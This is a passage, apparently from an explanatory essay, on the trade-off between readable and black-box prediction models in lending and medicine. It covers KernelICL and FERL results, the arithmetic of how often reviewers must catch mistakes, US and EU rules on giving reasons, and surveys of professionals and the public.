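Here *y* is 1 for a past borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Borrowers whom the network places close to the new applicant get more weight. In the simplest version, the five nearest borrowers get a weight of 0.2 each and everyone else gets zero. If three of the five defaulted, the model predicts a 60% chance of default, and a loan officer can look up all five cases.

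The team named the method KernelICL and tested it on 55 datasets. To measure how many cases a person would have to inspect, they calculated the effective number of cases that share the weight, as a percentage of the training data:

| Model | Accuracy | Training cases that share the weight |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, single model | 83.05% | Not visible |
| KernelICL, weights that fade with distance | 82.87% | 28.6% |
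| KernelICL, tuned number of neighbours | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| KernelICL, five neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The first two versions of KernelICL lose almost no accuracy, but 11.9% of 10,000 past borrowers is about 1,190 people, far too many for a loan officer to check. Cutting that number to five lowers accuracy by about 1.8 points compared with TabICL. This trade-off is much smaller than the six-rule model's.

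The weights also don't explain the main judgment, because a neural network determines which borrowers count as similar. On a diabetes dataset, Miftachov and colleagues found that the five chosen neighbours were especially close to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, both well-known risk factors. This is a reassuring check on the network's behaviour, but it is not a rule that the network follows.

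### Images and text

Few people expect a short rule list to match a neural network at recognising objects or understanding text. Rudin attributes neural networks' success at these tasks to the lack of noise in the data. The assumption that a simple model can approximate an accurate one also fails here, because no short list of conditions on individual pixels performs nearly as well as a good chair detector.

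An earlier survey by Rudin's group, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), nevertheless maintains that researchers have built interpretable networks for difficult image benchmarks without losing accuracy. But "interpretable" has a different meaning here. Some of these networks, for example, explain a label by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images, but millions of weights still determine which parts count as similar. Neuro-symbolic models are closer to readable, but they can misidentify what is in the image.

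### What counts as readable

Any estimate of how much accuracy interpretable models give up depends on which models the researchers accept as interpretable, and a model can meet one study's criterion but fail another's. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez count leaves or rules. Billa and colleagues limit trees to six questions in a row, which allows at most 64 leaves, because they consider deeper trees too hard to interpret. Kruschel and colleagues examine the graphs that their additive models produce. Miftachov and colleagues count the past cases behind a prediction.

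CART's trees have 175 leaves on average, which means at least seven or eight questions on an average path. An applicant can read the path that led to a refusal, but someone looking for a mistake like the asthma rule would have to read and compare all 175. If "readable" means that a person can take in the whole model, the fair comparison in the 30-dataset table is between the forest and the six-rule model, and the gap is nine points. The gap shrinks to 3.4 points if one readable path is enough, because the deep version of FERL then qualifies.

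All these measures assume that researchers can judge readability from the form of the model. In 2022 Bell and colleagues tested this assumption using models for two real public policy problems. They measured how well participants could anticipate or assess a model's output, and how well they felt they understood it. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Black boxes could be as understandable as the supposedly interpretable models, possibly because interpretable models have their own weaknesses and because extra information about a model can confuse people.

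Bell and colleagues measured a kind of understanding that is useful to someone who works with a model every day but not enough for finding hidden faults. A doctor could learn to predict a pneumonia model's output for most patients without ever noticing how asthma affects it.

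## How practitioners choose between a readable model and a more accurate one

A readable model that makes more mistakes can still lead to better decisions if its reasons help people catch enough of those mistakes. In the comparison on 30 datasets, the deep version of the rule learner FERL was wrong in 16.8% of cases and the random forest in 13.4%, or 168 and 134 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Reviewers would have to correct 34 of FERL's 168 mistakes, or 20%, to match the forest's error rate. For the six-rule version, which was wrong in 22.2% of cases, they would have to correct 40%.

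### How good the reviewers have to be

Reviewers also overturn some predictions that were right. If they do this to 3% of FERL's 832 right predictions, they add 25 mistakes, so they have to catch 59 of the 168 wrong ones, or 35%. For the six-rule model the figure rises to 50%. In general,

share of mistakes to catch = (*e*₁ − *e*₂ + *v*(1 − *e*₁)) / *e*₁

where *e*₁ is the readable model's error rate, *e*₂ is the black box's, and *v* is the share of right predictions that reviewers overturn. FERL makes about five right predictions for every wrong one, so each percentage point added to *v* cancels out about five percentage points of caught mistakes.

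The calculation assumes there are only two labels, so that overturning a wrong prediction always gives the right one. It also assumes that nobody corrects the forest's mistakes, though a reviewer who knows something about the case might catch some of them without a readable reason. If reviewers caught 10% of the forest's mistakes, about 121 would remain, and reviewers would have to catch 28% of FERL's mistakes to match that, even if they never overturned a right prediction.

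Real reviewers may overturn far more than 3% of correct predictions. In the used-car experiment, people who saw explanations overruled 37.7% of the AI's wrong advice, which is above the 35% threshold, but they also overruled 25.4% of its correct advice. If reviewers overruled FERL's predictions at these rates, its error rate would rise from 16.8% to about 32%. Loan officers may do better than members of the public judging car prices, but a lender can only find out by measuring both rates on cases with known outcomes.

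The two kinds of mistake also rarely cost the same. Suppose a bad loan costs a lender five times as much as turning away a good customer, and the mistakes divide like this (the split is invented):

| | Bad loans made | Good customers refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 68 | 100 | 68 × 5 + 100 = 440 |
| Black box | 64 | 70 | 64 × 5 + 70 = 390 |

Reviewers could make up the difference of 50 by stopping 10 of the 68 bad loans (15%) or by reversing 50 of the 100 wrongful refusals (50%). Objections will mostly correct wrongful refusals, the less costly mistake, because refused applicants have a reason to read the explanation and object to it, while people who get loans they can't repay do not. Each time the lender gives in to an applicant who then defaults, it has to reverse five more wrongful refusals to offset the loss.

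### Other benefits of a readable model

Repairing a rule changes every later decision made with it, not just one applicant's. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a year, and one of its rules covers 200 of them and gets 150 wrong. Reversing the rule's label would correct those 150 decisions but make the other 50 wrong. The net gain of 100 would offset almost a third of the 340 additional mistakes FERL would make compared with the forest. A learning program would not normally produce such a bad rule from its own training records, so repairs like this matter mainly when conditions have changed since the lender collected the data, or when the records don't reflect the intended use, as with the asthma rule.

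A readable reason also gives people something to contest. An applicant who learns that the lender refused them for an income under 20,000 can show that they earn 30,000. They can't easily contest the rule itself, because they don't have the lender's records.

Auditors can read a short rule list to check whether it uses features it shouldn't. They can count the mistakes of any model, readable or not, to find out whether they fall more heavily on one group. But if they find a disparity, a readable model makes it easier to see which conditions cause it.

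### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, lenders have to give reasons for refusing an application, whether or not their model is readable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary requires them to disclose the principal reasons but doesn't require a specific number. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without stating that the residence was too short.

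A rule list therefore provides more than the law requires, since a rule includes the threshold as well as the factor. A lender with a black box could try to comply by using a post-hoc tool to identify the most important features, but the tool may name the wrong ones. The law requires the explanation to be faithful to the lender's actual reasons but doesn't require the prediction to be correct, so a letter rejecting an applicant who would have repaid can still be lawful.

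In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that creditors who use complex algorithms must still disclose the specific principal reasons, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. A second circular told creditors not to pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately describe the decision. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. This removed the agency's interpretation but not the underlying duty, which is in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

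The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Lenders now have less legal incentive under this regulation to audit for such harm.

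The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) point out that this could require a company to do as little as mention that a computer system contributed to the decision, or as much as let people reproduce every significant step. The EU's Court of Justice ruled out the minimal reading in February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract. It held that a company must explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

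The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so a lender would need to check the current timetable.

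### Arguments for putting accuracy or readability first

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring explainable models in medicine if this makes diagnosis or treatment less accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to, because they could see that it helped patients. London argued that knowledge of causes in medicine is often incomplete or mistaken, so careful testing is a better safeguard than a plausible explanation. Patients could die if a requirement for explanations kept a more accurate system out of use.

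The strength of this argument depends on what the tests measure. For example, tests on hospital records did not reveal that the asthma rule was dangerous. London's standard would require evidence from the model's intended use, which is often hard to get.

A model that works for unknown reasons may also cause problems when circumstances change. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) borrow the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people use without understanding them. A drug can be effective alone but dangerous when combined with another, and doctors who don't know how it works may not foresee the danger. Nussberger and colleagues expect similar problems when several AI systems interact, for example when one diagnoses patients and another decides who gets a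 scarce treatment.

Rudin thinks careful work usually produces a model that is both readable and accurate, so her case for readable models doesn't depend on valuing readability above accuracy. In 2019 she suggested banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. Either rule would make a lender try to build a good readable model before claiming that it needs a black box. In 2025 Rudin also endorsed a remark by Breiman, which he attributed to friends in biostatistics, that doctors who have to choose between accuracy and interpretability will "go for interpretability".

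Many philosophers of machine learning think the choice between accuracy and readability is a moral one. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that the facts can sometimes settle it. They define a trade-off as a choice in which nobody can fully satisfy both aims at once and each option is better in some respect without being better overall. If a readable model is as accurate as the black box, it meets both aims, so there is no trade-off. They argue more generally that once people specify exactly where and why they will use a model, either some model meets both aims or one option is clearly preferable.

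Even if the lender in the loan example knows exactly how it will use the model, the result depends on treating a bad loan as five times as costly as a wrongful refusal. That ratio reflects the lender's interests, and a refused applicant might choose a very different one.

### How people in the field choose

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues would use the system. Some participants would accept some loss of performance for a model they could explain.

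Compliance can require explanations. A consultant who certifies AI systems told the researchers that without explainability "you would just not get the approval." Two other participants said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes in decision-making. The researchers did not check whether this understanding of the rules was correct, but even a mistaken belief could keep a bank from trying a black box.

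Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that regulators may need to accept limited explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess and manage the risks.

One of Evite and colleagues' participants had worked on a credit-scoring model for a bank in Asia. The model used unconventional information, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app, and helped the bank expand its credit card business by 40%. But the team had trouble explaining it to colleagues, who were used to the weights in a regression model and could not understand charts from SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. The data scientist had to translate the charts into descriptions of how each feature affected the score. A readable model with the same new information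 might also have done well, so the 40% growth doesn't show that the bank needed a black box.

Twenty interviews, mostly with Europeans, can't show how common these views are. Evite and colleagues used the rankings to start a conversation and did not analyse them statistically.

People who explain black-box models often choose their methods for convenience. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had picked a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 8 had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Even so, 26 of the 34 found the explanations at least moderately helpful. Only 3 named regulatory compliance as a goal,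 so the finance professionals' priorities may not be typical of other fields.

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Contrary to Breiman's description, most did not mind whether they could understand how a future AI system reached its conclusions, as long as it was highly accurate. One said that emergency department staff have no time to reason about a computer's output. Others compared the software to their own judgment, which also relies partly on instinct.

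But high accuracy was an assumption in these interviews. The same clinicians distrusted the ECG software they already had, and several had learned in training to ignore it. They also liked pictures highlighting the parts of the ECG that the computer's interpretation was based on. These let a doctor check the interpretation quickly, which may be more useful in an emergency than a full explanation of the algorithm.

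The choice of model may sometimes depend more on the timescale of the decision than on the practitioner's profession. In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) predicted bicycle traffic in four cities. They found that, among models usually considered interpretable, those that were easier to interpret tended to predict less well, but they found no such relationship among black boxes. They recommend the more interpretable model when performance is comparable. They also suggest that accuracy may matter more for day-to-day traffic management, and understanding more for a lasting decision such as where to build a bridge.

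### What the public prefers

Public preferences depend heavily on the decision in question. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe two citizens' juries held in England in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four possible uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems, and the combined votes were:

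| Use of AI | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought that a patient who receives a kidney mainly needs to know that it is a match. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve the next application, and many jurors doubted that any job had a single best person. They also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice.

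The choice of witnesses may have widened the difference. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them.

Larger surveys by Nussberger and colleagues also found that people are willing to give up explanations for accuracy. Across seven studies with 2,475 participants, people generally rated explainability as more than moderately important, even for systems that were 90% accurate. In two of the studies, participants chose a point on a scale between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate. Their average choice was on the accuracy side, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint.

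The preference for accuracy was stronger when the stakes were high or when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines in short supply, the same conditions in which people had rated explainability as most important. Stakes and scarcity had very little effect when each person saw only one level of each. Nussberger and colleagues also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive. The ends of the scale were far more extreme than a real choice between, say, 83% and 87% accuracy.

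Some surveys seem to show the opposite. Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary medical AI systems that differed in six ways, then estimated how much each difference influenced the choices. Explainability accounted for 27.3% of the total influence and performance for 6.6%. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore and got similar results, 27.7% for explainability and about 9% for performance.

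These percentages depend on the options people saw. In both surveys, every system performed at least as well as a doctor, but some offered no explanation. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have counted for more if some systems had been worse than doctors.

A survey of 3,000 American adults supports this interpretation. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, included AI systems that were worse than a general practitioner at diagnosing a rash. People were 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was as good as a general practitioner than if it was worse. Matching a specialist added another 5.7 points, and outperforming one added a further 7.7. The largest increase came from matching a general practitioner, a step that the Danish and Singaporean surveys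 left out. Bracic and colleagues did not test explainability, so their results can't show how people would weigh it against poor performance.

Results for patients also vary. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability had slightly more influence than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% against 16.0%).

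Many people care most about whether a doctor remains responsible for the decision. In the Danish survey, this factor accounted for 46.8% of the total influence, more than explainability and performance combined. It was also the most important factor in Singapore, at 31.5%.

### Combining readable and black-box models

A lender can keep a black-box model and add explanations to it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues that this can work better than replacing the model. In its experiments, the black box ranked cases slightly better than a readable additive model, with an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900. To measure what people lose by relying on explanations, the paper builds a predictor from the explanations and compares its performance with the black box's. The difference was small on the datasets tested.

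This is evidence that the explanations carried much of the information behind the predictions, but it doesn't show that people could use them to find mistakes. The paper also reports that during development, a programming error reversed the direction of every explanation from LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around one case. The researchers noticed and added an automatic check, but a loan officer who saw only the reversed reasons might have found them plausible.

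An auditor can look for problems in a black box by examining a surrogate, a readable model that imitates it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to search for the readable model that best matches the black box while penalising complexity. If the surrogate contains a suspicious rule, the auditor can change the feature that the rule uses and see whether the black box's label changes. Finding no suspicious rules is weak evidence that the black box has no problems, because the penalty tends to remove patterns that affect only a few people.

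Van der Veer and colleagues suggest showing users a simple model's result next to a complex one's. A reviewer could then check the cases where the two disagree. Suppose FERL and the forest disagree about 100 of 1,000 cases. With only two labels, one model must be right in each of these cases. The forest makes 34 fewer mistakes overall, so it is right in 67 of them and FERL in 33. A reviewer who always identified the right side would correct 33 of the forest's 134 mistakes but miss the other 101, because FERL makes them too.

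Another design uses rules for the easy cases and a black box for the rest. Suppose a lender keeps only the rules that were right at least 90% of the time on held-out records. These rules cover 600 of 1,000 applicants and get 60 wrong, and the black box gets 80 of the other 400 wrong, for a total of 140 mistakes. If the black box would have got only 48 of the first 600 wrong, using it for everyone would have led to 128 mistakes. The lender therefore makes 12 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions so that 600 applicants can be given the actual rule behind their decision. But the 400 applicants who get no readable reason are twice as likely to get a wrong decision, so they have more cause to ask for one.

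The lender could refer some of those 400 to a person. Suppose the black box gets 35 of its 100 least certain predictions wrong. Sending those 100 cases to a loan officer reduces mistakes only if the officer gets fewer than 35 wrong. That may be difficult if the records contain little useful information, but the officer can ask for more, for example by calling an applicant's employer. Many people would also welcome the referral for its own sake. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, having a clinician present made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, about the same effect as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one.
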